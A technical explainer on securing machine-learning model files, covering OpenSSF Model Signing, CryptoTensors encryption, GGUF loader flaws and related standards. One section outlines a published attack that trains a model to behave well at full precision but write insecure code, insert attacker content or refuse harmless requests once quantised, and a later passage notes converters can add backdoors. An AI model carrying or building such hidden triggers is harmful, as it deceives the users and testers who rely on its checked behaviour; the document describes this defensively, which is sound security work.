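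GGUF files contain no instructions like those in a pickle file, but these flaws show that they can still be unsafe to open. A signature from a trusted publisher would help, provided the user's software checks it before the loader reads the file. This favours detached signatures, because a separate tool can hash the whole file as plain bytes without interpreting it. If the signature were in the metadata, the software would have to read the metadata of an untrusted file to find it, and some of these flaws were in the code that does this.

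### Models that misbehave only after quantisation

Egashira and colleagues found a way to make a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves after it is converted to GGUF, even if the person converting it is honest.

The attack exploits rounding. With the scale and minimum from the earlier example, every weight between 0.05 and 0.15 becomes 0.1, so an attacker can move a weight anywhere in that range without affecting the quantised model. The attacker first trains a model to misbehave, then works out how far each weight can move. Next, the attacker retrains the model to behave well while keeping each weight within its range. The published model passes ordinary tests, but quantising it largely undoes the retraining, and the bad behaviour returns.

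K-quants make this harder, because the scale depends on all the weights in a group and can shift when any of them changes. The researchers therefore let each weight move only between its original value and its quantised one, which in the example means between 0.13 and 0.10. They also kept some weights fixed, including the largest and smallest in each group, which left about 75–82% free to move. Most weights still round to the same value as before, but not all are guaranteed to.

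The researchers tested the attack on three language models and nine k-quant types, and found that one model could target all nine types at once. The abstract gives these results:

| Behaviour after quantisation | Δ |
|---|---|
| Writing insecure code | 88.7% |
| Inserting content chosen by the attacker | 85.0% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 30.1% |

The 88.7% is therefore a result for insecure code only. The abstract does not define Δ, the usual symbol for a difference, but here it most likely means the gap, in percentage points, between the full-precision and quantised versions of the same model. The figure is not the share of GGUF models that are vulnerable, or the chance that an ordinary model will become unsafe when quantised. The attacker has to train the model for this purpose and then persuade people to convert and use it.

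Signatures would not reveal this attack, because nobody tampers with a file. The attacker could validly sign the original model, and an honest volunteer could validly sign the GGUF version along with an accurate attestation naming its source. Once someone noticed the problem, the attestation would help trace it to the attacker's model and find other conversions of that model. To catch the problem earlier, someone would have to test the quantised file itself, since the original would behave well in tests.

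## OpenSSF Model Signing: one signature file for any format

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) protects a whole folder of model files with one signature file. This file lists the hash of every other file, so it works the same way for pickle, safetensors, ONNX and GGUF. It can also cover the configuration, tokenizer and Python code that come with the weights. Developers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer released the first stable version of the signing tool in April 2025 and published the format as a specification in June. NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes on its own hub, but most people who download models elsewhere still have no signature to check, or have to check it themselves.

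### From a folder to a signature

The signing tool first hashes every file in the model's folder, usually with SHA-256. It can split a very large file into sections, called shards, and hash them in parallel. It then writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its hash. By default, it skips files that belong to Git, the version-control system behind Hugging Face's repositories.

Next, the tool packages the manifest in three layers, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes in detail:

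| Layer | What it holds |
|---|---|
| in-toto statement | The manifest, with a label that identifies it as a model signature |
| DSSE envelope | The statement and the digital signature |
| Sigstore bundle | The envelope and the information needed to check the signature |

in-toto is an open-source project for recording how people make software. Its statements are JSON documents with four fields, according to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*: the version of the format, the subject, the type of claim, and the claim itself, called the predicate. The same layout could hold other attestations, such as a model's test score.

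Descriptions of OMS differ on where the manifest goes. The tool's documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), lists the files as subjects. A tutorial, *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, puts them in the predicate with one overall hash. A GitHub proposal by ralphbean, *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, uses the overall hash as the subject. The documentation is probably out of date, because the developers changed the layout shortly before version 1.0. Other documents can use the overall hash to refer to the entire model.

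The tool signs the statement with the private key and puts the statement and signature in one Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), so users don't need a separate file for each. The signature covers the statement's exact bytes, so a program can check the signature before interpreting the statement's JSON.

The Sigstore bundle adds the public key, the certificates or an entry from Sigstore's public log, depending on how the developer signed. The tool uses this format even when the developer does not use Sigstore's online service. It saves the bundle as a JSON file, called `model.sig` by default, and leaves the model's files unchanged.

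### Verifying a model

To verify a model, the tool checks the signature in `model.sig`, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

Suppose a developer signs a folder with three files. To keep the hashes easy to reproduce, `model.safetensors` contains only the word "hello", `config.json` contains the letter "a" and `tokenizer.json` contains "b". An attacker then changes the configuration to "c" and adds a file called `model.py`, which contains "d". The table shows the start of each hash:

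| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the file received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | 2cf24dba | 2cf24dba | Match |
| `config.json` | ca978112 | 2e7d2c03 | Changed |
| `tokenizer.json` | 3e23e816 | 3e23e816 | Match |
| `model.py` | None | 18ac3e73 | Not in the manifest |

The signature is still valid because the attacker has not touched `model.sig`, but verification fails because two files do not match the manifest. If the attacker changed the manifest to match the files, the signature would no longer be valid. The attacker could also sign a new manifest with their own key, but then the signer would not be the one the user expects.

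In a real attack, the new configuration could make Hugging Face's Transformers library run the added Python file, as in the fake Llama model that JFrog found. Signing only some of the files leaves such attacks possible. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) makes this point about an attack through templates.

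The tool also detects missing files. Red Hat signed IBM's Granite 3.2 language model, deleted its `config.json` and got the error "Signature mismatch" when verifying it. This can inconvenience users who need only part of a repository, such as the safetensors copy of the weights but not the pickle copy. IBM tells users to download all the files before verifying a Granite model.

Version 1.1 added an option to ignore files that are not in the manifest. With this option, verification in the example would still fail because of the changed configuration, but not because of `model.py`. The option can be dangerous when an extra file is harmful by itself. For instance, older versions of Hugging Face's diffusers library could run a file called `None.py` without any change to the configuration.

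### The time it takes to hash a large model

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends checking a model right after downloading it and ideally again just before loading it. Each check has to read the whole model. In tests reported in *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds, and many current models are far larger. The paper's own system, also called Sentry, hashes models on a graphics processor and was up to 269 times as fast as the paper's baseline on an ordinary processor.

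The time a check adds depends on when the files are hashed. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) found that downloading a 140 GB model to a server took 37 minutes. Hashing the files afterwards brought the total to 57 minutes, but hashing them as they arrived added less than 0.1%.

The second pass was slow because the server had to read all 140 GB back from disk, so a faster disk would shorten it. Hashing during the download removes almost all the time the first check adds, but it doesn't speed up a later check before loading. A company that wants to protect the model until it is loaded, without a slow second pass, may need something like Sentry, or storage that nobody can alter after the first check.

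### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

OMS lets developers choose how to sign:

| Method | What the signer has to protect | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary key | A private key, usually in a file | The matching public key |
| Certificate | A private key | The certificate of an authority the verifier trusts |
| Hardware key | A device that holds the private key | The public key or a trusted certificate |
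| Sigstore | An online account | The account's identity and login provider |

An ordinary key is the simplest choice, but anyone who copies the private key can sign as the developer until users learn to reject that key. A certificate attaches a name to the key, but developers can sign their own certificates, in which case no outside organisation has confirmed the name.

A hardware key makes the private key much harder to copy because it stays on the device. Malicious software on the developer's computer might still make the device sign something. OMS has supported these devices since version 1.1, through the standard PKCS #11 interface.

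With Sigstore, the developer doesn't have to keep a private key. The tool opens a login page from a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. After the developer logs in, Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that connects a temporary key to the account. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log whose existing entries no one can change.

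The certificate has usually expired by the time a user checks the model, but the timestamp in the log entry shows that the developer signed while the certificate was still valid.

The log can also expose misuse of a signing identity. If an employee secretly signs a model with the company's identity, or an attacker takes over a developer's account and signs one, the signature appears in the public log. But the company or developer has to watch the log to notice, and users may already have accepted the model by then. Sigstore advises signers to monitor the log and is developing a program to do this automatically.

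Mihai Maruseac, who leads the OMS project, recommends Sigstore. In an OpenSSF podcast in July 2026, he described the older methods as a stopgap for organisations that have not adopted it. Some may need the older methods for longer because, as Kliukovkin points out, computers cut off from the internet cannot reach the public Sigstore service and have to use keys or certificates. Companies can also run a private Sigstore service, which would keep the names of unreleased models and their signers out of the public log.

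### Knowing whose signature to expect

Anyone with a Google account can get a valid Sigstore signature, so a user has to know which identity should have signed the model. For its Granite models, IBM gives the email address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and the URL of its login service. The user enters both in the verification command. Verification would fail for a signature from any other account, even a valid signature on a model whose page carried IBM's name.

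The tool has no default identity because no default would be sensible. Users need to find the right identity somewhere an attacker is unlikely to control. The description in the model's repository is a poor source, for the same reason that the hashes in `onnx.hub` were.

NVIDIA signs its models with a certificate. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the public certificate from NVIDIA's hub, NGC, which also supplies the models and signatures. An attacker who controlled the hub could replace all three. Someone downloading everything for the first time would not notice, because they would have no saved copy of the genuine certificate to compare.

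The user should also know which model and version to expect. An attacker who controls the storage could supply an older release with a known flaw, or a different model from the same developer, and either would have a valid signature from the right identity. Kliukovkin therefore proposes that companies specify the model's name and, where possible, its version in their rules. They could instead specify the exact hash, which would exclude every other release.

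### Why the signature is in a separate file

CoSAI considered putting the signature inside the model file, but this would mean changing every format, and the number of formats keeps growing. A detached signature works with all of them unchanged. This argument is strong for a hub that hosts many formats but weaker for a company that uses only one. CryptoTensors instead builds signatures into safetensors.

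A detached signature is also more secure, because the verifier can hash the model as plain bytes before any loader parses the untrusted file. Loaders can have flaws, as llama.cpp's GGUF loader did. The verifier still has to read `model.sig`, but that is a small JSON file in a much simpler format.

CoSAI also rejected signing each file separately. Users would have to download and check several signatures, and someone could combine validly signed files from different versions. One signature over the manifest shows which files belong together.

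Red Hat adds that signing the whole model as a single block would force developers to sign everything again after a small change. OMS only partly avoids this, because changing one file also changes the manifest, which must then be signed again. But the developer could reuse the hashes of unchanged files, and signing a short manifest takes little work.

CoSAI compared several existing formats and services before recommending OMS:

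| Alternative | What it is | CoSAI's objection |
|---|---|---|
| SPDX | A standard for listing software components | More features than a signature needs |
| C2PA | A standard for recording the origin of media | More features than a signature needs |
| OCI image format | A standard for packaging containers | More features than a signature needs |
| PKCS#7 | An established format for signed data | Large signatures and slower performance |
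| COSE | A signature format for compact binary data | Complex to implement and manage |
| Notary | A system for signing containers | Requires Docker or similar tools, and does not scale to large models |
| AWS Signer | Amazon's signing service | Ties users to Amazon |

Requiring container software would be a real obstacle, because many developers share models as ordinary files. The complaint about PKCS#7's size seems minor, because the signature would cover a short manifest and sit beside gigabytes of weights. CoSAI gives no measurements to support the complaint about size, and it acknowledges that PKCS#7 and COSE suit some complex workflows better.

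CoSAI's recommendation is also not independent of the project. Maruseac was one of the paper's editors, and the contributors included other OMS developers.

### Three levels of signing

CoSAI describes three levels of maturity that an organisation can work towards. At the first level, which OMS already supports, a signature shows who released a model and that its files have not changed.

The second level links signatures to show how models relate to each other. If a company trains a public model further and then quantises it, signed records would link each new version to the one it was made from. An investigator who found a problem in the original could then look for every model derived from it.

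At the third level, signed attestations also record details such as training data, test results and compliance with regulations. Software could automatically apply a company's rules to these attestations, for example by rejecting any model without a test result from the company's own quality team. The attestations would still be claims by whoever signed them, so CoSAI expects users to decide whose claims to believe and to stop trusting anyone who is found to have made a false one.

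### Who signs models and who checks them

NVIDIA has signed all its own models on NGC since March 2025, making NGC the first major hub with signed models. Signed models have a badge on their page, and users can download the signature and check it with the OMS tool. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so the signature does not show whether someone altered the model between training and signing. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication.

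IBM also signs Granite models, but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing uses.

It is less clear how far Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, has adopted OMS. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that OMS had been integrated into Kaggle, but elsewhere calls the work an experiment and a prototype. A year later, Maruseac explained that Kaggle's upload software creates a signature and its servers verify it, but did not say how many models this covers.

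In the Kaggle design, the hub confirms the uploader's identity to Sigstore, and the upload software signs the model automatically. Developers do little extra work, but users must trust the hub to identify people correctly. A compromised hub might be able to sign a model under someone else's name, although the signature would still appear in Sigstore's log.

Hugging Face does not sign models with OMS or verify their signatures. Ralphbean's proposal describes signing by the hub as a feature that Hugging Face does not yet have and that the OMS project hopes to arrange. Developers can still upload a `model.sig` file with their model, and users can check it themselves. Hugging Face also supports signed Git commits, which are signed records of changes to a repository. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face had no stated policy on signing.

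PyTorch and Ollama do not yet use OMS. Maruseac hopes that PyTorch will eventually verify a model before loading it, and suggests that volunteers could add the same check to Ollama. Google (2025) described a similar goal, in which the framework signs and verifies models without changes to the developer's training code. These integrations would probably help users more than another signing option would, because users would no longer have to run a separate command.

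Some software can already enforce the check on company servers. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers. The tool verifies a model before the program that uses it starts, and blocks the program if the check fails. It checks only programs that an administrator has labelled, and it was an early test version when Sigstore announced it. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, which runs models on Kubernetes, but the proposal was still under review in July 2026.

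In February 2026, a developer presented a version of the OMS tool written in Go, the language of most Sigstore software, and later offered it to the project. Automated tests show that it can exchange signatures with version 1.1.1 of the original Python tool, which is good evidence that the format does not depend on one program.

No one appears to have published a count of OMS-signed models or of users who verify them. Sigstore's log could not provide a full count of signed models, because developers who sign with ordinary keys or certificates, as NVIDIA does, don't have to record their signatures there. Verifications would be even harder to count, because users can run the check on their own computers without reporting it. The known examples show that large publishers can use OMS, but they don't show that most users benefit from it.

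### From version 1.0 to version 2

Version 1.0, released on 4 April 2025, settled on one signature format after a period of testing. It could not verify signatures in a test format that some organisations were already using for real models. NVIDIA was probably one of them, as it had started signing in March. Version 1.0.1 restored support for the old signatures and copied the old version's errors so that those signatures would verify.

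The same update fixed a more serious problem. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the command-line tool in version 1.0 could report success after verification had failed. An automated system that relied on this result would have accepted an altered model.

Version 1.1 followed in October 2025. It added support for hardware keys, private Sigstore services and another hash function, BLAKE3, and gave clearer explanations when verification failed. Version 1.1.1, released on 10 October, fixed an error that stopped other programs from signing with the default settings. In July 2026, Maruseac said that version 1.2 would be released soon, with features contributed by the community.

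Version 2 is a larger change. OMS currently puts each attestation in its own file, so a model that several organisations have trained, tested and converted could end up with dozens of files. The developers want to combine the attestations in a single file and keep supporting existing signatures. They also plan to support signing datasets and the instruction files that AI agents use. This should need few changes, because the tool already treats a model as a folder of files.

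One proposal would put each signed attestation on its own line in a file called `model.sigstore.jsonl`. A model might have one line for the developer's signature, one for its training record and one for a security test. Anyone could add a line later without changing the others. But an attacker could delete the security test's line, and the two remaining signatures would still be valid.

If the developer's signature covered the whole file, every new attestation would invalidate it. In another GitHub discussion, *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues against this design and suggests that users should require the attestations they need. For example, a company could reject any model without a security test signed by a particular team.

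This rule would catch a missing test that the company expected, but not the deletion of an unexpected warning, such as a later report that the model leaks private data. A public list of all attestations for a model could help, but users would have to check it. In July 2026, the developers had not yet agreed on a format.

### What a valid signature does not prove

A detached signature is easy to lose. Someone may copy the model without `model.sig`, and most loaders will open the model anyway. An attacker who controls the storage can also delete the signature. Kliukovkin therefore argues that a server should refuse to start a model if the signature is missing or the verification software crashes. A setting that only displays a warning gives no real protection. The stricter rule lets an attacker stop a model from running by deleting its signature, but Kliukovkin considers this better than running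 an altered model.

After the files pass the check, another program with access to them could still change them before the model loads. Kliukovkin's design reduces this risk by giving the model server read-only access, but it still relies on other programs that share the storage not to change the files.

Signing eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model only for users who verify the signature and know whose identity to expect, though CoSAI writes that the risk is "completely eliminated". CoSAI's suggestion that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" doesn't follow, because a signature on a harmful model would be evidence of who released it.

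A harmful model can also carry a valid signature, whether its maker intended the harm or signed the model without knowing that someone had tampered with the training data. Maruseac notes that people cannot tell from the weights whether a model is malicious, so users still need to test it and restrict what it can do.

Quantised models are a particular problem because they are often converted by someone other than the developer. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest converter can add a backdoor and still sign the result with a valid signature.

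One solution is for someone else to repeat the conversion and compare the hashes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded everything needed for this check, partly because GGUF has no field for details of the computer and software that made the file.

Liu and Tsai tried the conversion themselves for four repositories that gave more information than most. They could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published details alone. After adding a compiler setting that affects how the program rounds numbers and, for some models, a list of which tensors to store at higher precision, they reproduced seven of eight quantised files exactly on one common type of processor and five on another.

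An attestation could include these details and the hashes of the original and converted files, so that others could check the conversion without trusting the converter. The calibration data would have to be supplied too, because Liu and Tsai could not recreate it exactly. But a matching hash would show only that the conversion was done as described. It would not reveal whether someone had prepared the original model to misbehave after quantisation, as in Egashira and colleagues' attack.

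## CryptoTensors: signing and encryption inside the model file

CryptoTensors extends safetensors with encryption and a signature, both stored in the model file. A company could put an encrypted model on a public hub, and only people with the key could use it. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, December 2025) introduced the design and tested a prototype. A public library now implements a version of it, and the latest release of the Python package, CryptoTensors (2026), dates from 2 March. The encryption adds almost nothing to the file's size but makes loading much slower. The signature covers only the file's header, which makes it weaker than it looks.

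### The four extra fields

Safetensors already has a section of the header for text notes, called `__metadata__`. CryptoTensors adds four entries to it:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `__crypto_keys__` | The names of the encryption and signing keys, and where to find them |
| `__encryption__` | What the loader needs, besides the master key, to decrypt each tensor |
| `__policy__` | Rules about who may load the model and on what kind of machine |
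| `__signature__` | A signature of the rest of the header |

The header stays readable, so a loader can find one tensor without decrypting the others. Anyone can therefore also see the tensors' names and shapes, which reveal the architecture and may show which public model the developer started from. Neither the paper's design nor the library's code encrypts the entire header with the master key, although the introduction to the CryptoTensors library says that they do.

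### One tensor from saving to loading

The 2×2 tensor from the safetensors example holds the numbers 1 to 4 in 16 bytes. To encrypt it, the CryptoTensors library generates a random 32-byte key for this tensor alone and uses it with AES-GCM, a standard encryption method. The encrypted data is also 16 bytes long, so the tensor's offsets stay the same. AES-GCM also produces a tag, a short check value that depends on the key and the encrypted bytes. If someone without the key changes a byte, the tag no longer matches and the library does not decrypt the tensor.

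The loader will need the tensor's key, but storing it openly in the file would defeat the purpose. The library therefore "wraps" it, which means encrypting it with a master key that stays outside the file. The header then holds five items for this tensor:

| Item | Purpose | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| `iv` | Random starting value for encrypting the tensor | 12 |
| `tag` | Check value for the tensor | 16 |
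| `wrapped_key` | The tensor's key, encrypted with the master key | 32 |
| `key_iv` | Random starting value for encrypting the key | 12 |
| `key_tag` | Check value for the key | 16 |

These 88 bytes become 124 characters of text in the header. Zhu and colleagues measured about 250 bytes per tensor, including names and punctuation. The largest model they tested, Qwen3-32B, has 707 tensors and takes up about 65 GB, and encrypting all of it added only 178 KB.

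Wrapping also lets a company change the master key without re-encrypting the weights. For Qwen3-32B, the library would have to re-encrypt only about 23 KB of tensor keys. The company could use this to give each customer a different master key. But every copy would still share the same tensor keys, so if one customer leaked them, they could be used to decrypt every customer's copy.

After encrypting the tensors, the library signs the header with Ed25519, a widely used signature method, and adds the signature as the last field. To check the signature, the library removes it, writes the header out again as JSON and compares the result with what the developer signed. Software written in another language would have to produce exactly the same JSON, including the order of the entries. OMS avoids this problem by signing the stored bytes.

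In the paper's design, the loader fetches the public key, checks the signature and then checks the policy. It requests the master key only after these checks, either from a local file or from a key broker service, a server that controls access to keys. The loader sends the service the header and some facts about the machine, such as a device identifier. The service repeats the checks and releases the master key if the policy allows it. When a program first requests the tensor, the loader unwraps the tensor's key, checks the tag and decrypts the 16 bytes.

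The released library, version 0.2.3, does less than this. It fetches the master key before it checks the signature or the policy. Its standard interface for key services passes on only the key's name and address, so a service would need some other way to examine the header or the machine. The library's policy code does not yet take in any information about the machine, and the default policy allows everything, so a company could not rely on the policy to restrict its model to approved computers.

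Even a finished local policy would be easy to bypass, because a user with the master key could delete the check from the open-source loader. A remote service offers more control because it can withhold the key.

### How much slower encrypted models are

Zhu and colleagues tested six Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights, and ran each test 20 times. They encrypted every tensor and compared saving and loading times with those for ordinary safetensors files. On average, saving took about 60% longer. Loading took about 125% longer in NumPy, a widely used Python library for arrays of numbers, and about 5,800% longer in PyTorch.

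The times for the largest model show why the two loading figures are so different:

| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary safetensors | Encrypted | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving to a file, PyTorch | 76.9 s | 150.4 s | 96% |
| Saving to a file, NumPy | 76.0 s | 139.1 s | 83% |
| Loading, PyTorch | 1.6 s | 95.3 s | 5,982% |
| Loading, NumPy | 41.4 s | 95.0 s | 130% |

Encrypted files take about 95 seconds to load in both PyTorch and NumPy, but ordinary files load much faster in PyTorch. It uses memory mapping, in which the operating system makes the file available as if it were already in memory, so PyTorch can use the numbers without copying them. NumPy's loader copies them, which takes 41 seconds.

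The 1.6 seconds is also a best case. The test server stored the models on a 7,200 rpm hard disk, and such disks typically read about 200 to 250 MB per second. Reading 65 GB at that speed takes more than four minutes, so the file must already have been in memory from an earlier run. On a first load from the same disk, an extra 94 seconds would add roughly a third to the time.

Most of the delay comes from copying data. Zhu and colleagues timed each step for one encrypted tensor of about 300 MB in PyTorch:

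| Step | Time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the encrypted data | 0.185 s | 45% |
| Decrypting it | 0.055 s | 14% |
| Turning the result into a Python object | 0.168 s | 41% |

At that rate, decryption alone would take about 12 seconds for the 32B model. A better loader could save most of the 95 seconds, though it would still be several times slower than memory mapping. Copying also accounted for most of the extra time when saving, at 78% for a tensor of the same size. The copies use memory too, and loading an encrypted model in PyTorch took about three times as much memory as loading an ordinary one.

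The released library tries to fix this by splitting each tensor into 2 MB chunks, each with its own tag, and decrypting several at once. It can also pass the decrypted data to Python without copying it again. The project's introduction to the library gives no timings for the new version, so the published figures describe only the prototype.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the prototype inside two popular programs for running language models. The 32B model took 108 seconds to load instead of 21 in Hugging Face's Transformers, and 112 seconds instead of 8 in vLLM. The paper reports an average slowdown of about eight times for vLLM, but the individual results work out at about 13 times. Once loaded, the models generated text at nearly their normal speed. The delay would hardly matter on a server that runs one model for weeks, but it could be a problem for a service that starts models on demand.

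Encrypting only some of the tensors is faster than encrypting them all. For the 8B model, encrypting a random 10% of them added about 5% to the time needed to save the model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that partial encryption can still give strong protection if the developer chooses the most important weights, but they measured only time and memory, not whether someone could repair a partly encrypted model. If the developer had started from a public model, an attacker might be able to replace the encrypted tensors with the original ones.

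### Weights that the signature does not protect

Another drawback of partial encryption is that the signature does not protect the values of unencrypted tensors. The signed header contains a tag for each encrypted tensor, which lets the loader detect whether an outsider has changed that tensor. Unencrypted tensors have no tag, and nothing else in the header depends on their values.

A developer might encrypt most of a model but leave the 2×2 tensor unencrypted. An attacker could then flip the sign of its first number, as in the earlier example, without changing the header. The signature would still be valid, and the library would return the altered tensor. The paper's claim that the signature ensures "file integrity and authenticity" is therefore wrong for any file with unencrypted tensors.

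The library also creates no signature unless the developer encrypts at least one tensor. The developer of an open model could get around this by encrypting everything and publishing the master key, but then the tags would no longer stop forgery. As with HMAC, anyone who has the key to check a tag can also forge one. With AES-GCM, a key holder can even construct different data that matches the existing tag, without changing the header or its signature.

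Private models with several customers have the same weakness, since any customer could alter a copy being sent to another customer. A signed SHA-256 hash of each tensor would prevent this, because having the secret key does not help anyone find different data with the same hash.

The signature covers one safetensors file, but a large model may have several, along with a configuration, a tokenizer and sometimes Python code. An attacker could mix files from different releases, or put malicious code beside a genuine encrypted file, and every signature would still be valid. A developer can guard against both attacks by encrypting the model first and then signing the whole folder with OMS. A hub could check that signature without being able to read the weights. But if each customer had a different master key, each copy would have a different header and need its own OMS signature.

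### Where the loader gets the public key

An attacker who rewrites the header can sign it again with a new key, so the loader needs a reliable way to find the original signer's public key. In the paper, the loader finds the key through an address in the header, which the attacker can also change. `onnx.hub` had the same weakness, because the expected hashes came from the same place as the model. Zhu and colleagues assume that the key service is trustworthy, but they do not explain how a loader would recognise an address that leads to a different service.

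The released CryptoTensors library can avoid this problem if a developer sets it up carefully. Its key-handling code always gives priority to a public key supplied by the program that loads the model. If the program supplies none, the library looks among keys the user has registered, in an environment variable (a setting on the user's computer), and in a local file whose path the header can specify.

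The search for local key files is on by default and can be exploited. If an attacker can get a key file onto the computer at a predictable location, perhaps as part of a download, the altered header can point to it and the signature will appear valid. A program can prevent this by supplying the expected public key itself, or by turning off the file search and using only registered keys.

Neither precaution helps if the attacker removes the signature. When a file has no `__encryption__` field, the library treats it as an ordinary safetensors file and skips the signature check, even if the program has supplied a key. An attacker who can't edit the original weights without the master key could still replace the entire file with an unencrypted model. To catch this, the program itself has to reject any unencrypted file when the model should be encrypted.

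### Decrypted weights in memory

CryptoTensors does not protect the weights after decryption. The library keeps them in ordinary memory and passes them to PyTorch or NumPy, where a user can save them as a plain safetensors file. It wipes some copies of the keys after use, but it also keeps the master key as ordinary text, which it does not wipe.

The paper assumes an attacker who has the file but not the keys. CryptoTensors can protect a model copied from a hub or a stolen disk, but it cannot stop a paying customer from decrypting the model and passing it on.

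One way to restrict customers is to use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose memory the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A key service could release the master key only to such an environment. Zhu and colleagues plan to describe a more complete system with a key service, but they have not yet built one. Another approach, homomorphic encryption, computes on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It is far too slow for most uses. According to the paper, a model with about 100 million weights takes several minutes for each pass.

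### The case for built-in protection

Despite these flaws, there are good reasons to put the protection inside the file. Unlike OMS's `model.sig`, a built-in signature stays with the model when someone copies the model, and removing the signature takes a deliberate change.

The loader can also check tensors as it reads them, so a processor that needs only one-eighth of the weights can check just that share. OMS has to hash the whole model first. OMS also leaves a gap between checking the file and loading it, when the file could change. CryptoTensors closes this gap by reading the encrypted bytes into memory and then checking and decrypting that copy, which later changes to the file don't affect.

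Neither advantage depends on encryption. A safetensors header with a signed hash for each tensor would give open models both, without secret keys for users to manage. CryptoTensors does not offer this, but its design shows that the existing header could hold these hashes.

The main drawback is that a loader has to interpret an untrusted header before it can check the signature. A detached signature avoids this. Another problem is that an ordinary safetensors loader can open an encrypted file, because the layout is the same, but ignores the signature and returns scrambled numbers. The user may see only a model that produces nonsense. The version number that Trail of Bits recommended for safetensors would have helped.

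The CryptoTensors project offers a replacement for the official safetensors library so that existing programs can work with encrypted models. Users uninstall the official package and install one with the same name from the project's GitHub page. They do not have to change their code, but they have to trust the replacement with every safetensors model they load, encrypted or not.

### Earlier encrypted formats

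Companies could already encrypt models before CryptoTensors, usually with a tool tied to one format or program. Zhu and colleagues compare three:

| System | Developer | Limits, according to Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVINO | Intel | Works with specific formats and depends on its own software |
| Windows ML | Microsoft | Works with specific formats, such as ONNX, and depends on its own software |
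| Tensorizer | CoreWeave | Has its own format and limited key management, and mainly suits cloud services |

These descriptions come from a competitor, and the paper does not test any of the three systems for speed or security. But its criticism of their portability is reasonable, because a company that uses several of them would need a separate encrypted copy of a model for each. CryptoTensors reduces this problem for programs that already read safetensors, although they still need the new library.

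Some tools hide more of the model than CryptoTensors does. Unity's *Encrypt a model*, a guide for the company's game-development software, describes encrypting both the model's description and its weights, so nobody can read either from the disk without the key. This suits a company that wants to keep its architecture secret. CryptoTensors leaves the architecture visible so that loaders can find individual tensors.

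### The dispute over encrypted weights

Companies have two main reasons to encrypt weights. Training a model can be very expensive, and anyone who copies the weights gets the result for free. Zhu and colleagues also point to models trained further on medical, legal or financial records. These models may have memorised private details, so their weights can be as sensitive as the records themselves. Encryption keeps strangers from reading the weights, but an authorised user might still get the model to repeat some of those details.

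The same secrecy makes a model harder for outsiders to inspect. Without the key, a researcher cannot run it, quantise it to look for the kind of hidden behaviour that Egashira and colleagues created, or compare its weights with those of a public model. A virus scanner could not recognise a program hidden in an encrypted tensor either. The configuration, chat template and any Python code remain readable, so people can still check them for the attacks seen in 2026.

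How much encryption limits independent scrutiny depends on what the company would do without it. If the company would publish the weights openly, encryption reduces scrutiny. But many companies would instead keep the model on their own servers. An encrypted file may then give outsiders more access, since a hospital could run the model on its own computers and test it on its own cases without sending patient records elsewhere.

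A company can also give an independent tester a master key. That allows a proper inspection, but the company chooses the tester and can refuse anyone it expects to be critical. By contrast, anyone can check a signature without the company's permission.

Encryption can also make customers dependent on a key service. If the service breaks down, closes or cuts off a customer, that customer may be unable to load a model already on their own disk. The service could also record each request for a key. Some of this is useful to the company that owns the model, because it can stop supplying keys when a licence ends.

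KoalaVault already offers a hosted service of this kind. Its command-line tool, *Koava*, converts safetensors files to CryptoTensors, uploads them to the company's platform and can publish them on Hugging Face. The CryptoTensors library can load add-ons that connect it to key services, but only if they are signed by a developer on a built-in list. KoalaVault is the only developer on the list in version 0.2.3. The restriction is sensible because an add-on can run any code on the user's computer, but another company would need the library to be changed before its own add-on would load.

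Customers can avoid the dependence by keeping the master key in a local file, which also works on computers with no internet connection. The company can then no longer withdraw access. As a compromise, the two sides could ask a third party to hold a copy of the key and release it only if the service shuts down.

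## Other candidates for a shared specification

Four other projects have tried to standardise how people store, package or sign models. IEEE, an engineering association, publishes a standard for representing and distributing models. The Khronos Group, an industry consortium, created the Neural Network Exchange Format (NNEF) around the same time as ONNX. ModelPack defines how to store models in the registries that companies already use for software. The newest is a draft that one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It would link a model's training data, weights and answers in a chain of signatures.

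| | Graph | Weights | Signature | Encryption | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 2941 | Yes | Yes | Refers to a signature standard | Refers to RSA, which can encrypt or sign | Not in the public summary |
| NNEF | Yes | Yes | No | Left to the archive that holds the files | No |
| ModelPack | Only if a packaged file has one | Any format | Attached in the registry | Left to other tools | Attached in the registry |
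| IETF draft | No | Only their hashes | Yes | No | Yes |

### IEEE 2941

IEEE (2022) published standard 2941-2021 on 18 March 2022 and lists it as active. It covers an interface for developing models, a shared way to represent them, a coding format and a packaging format. The working group that wrote it has since published standards for operators and for the programs that run models.

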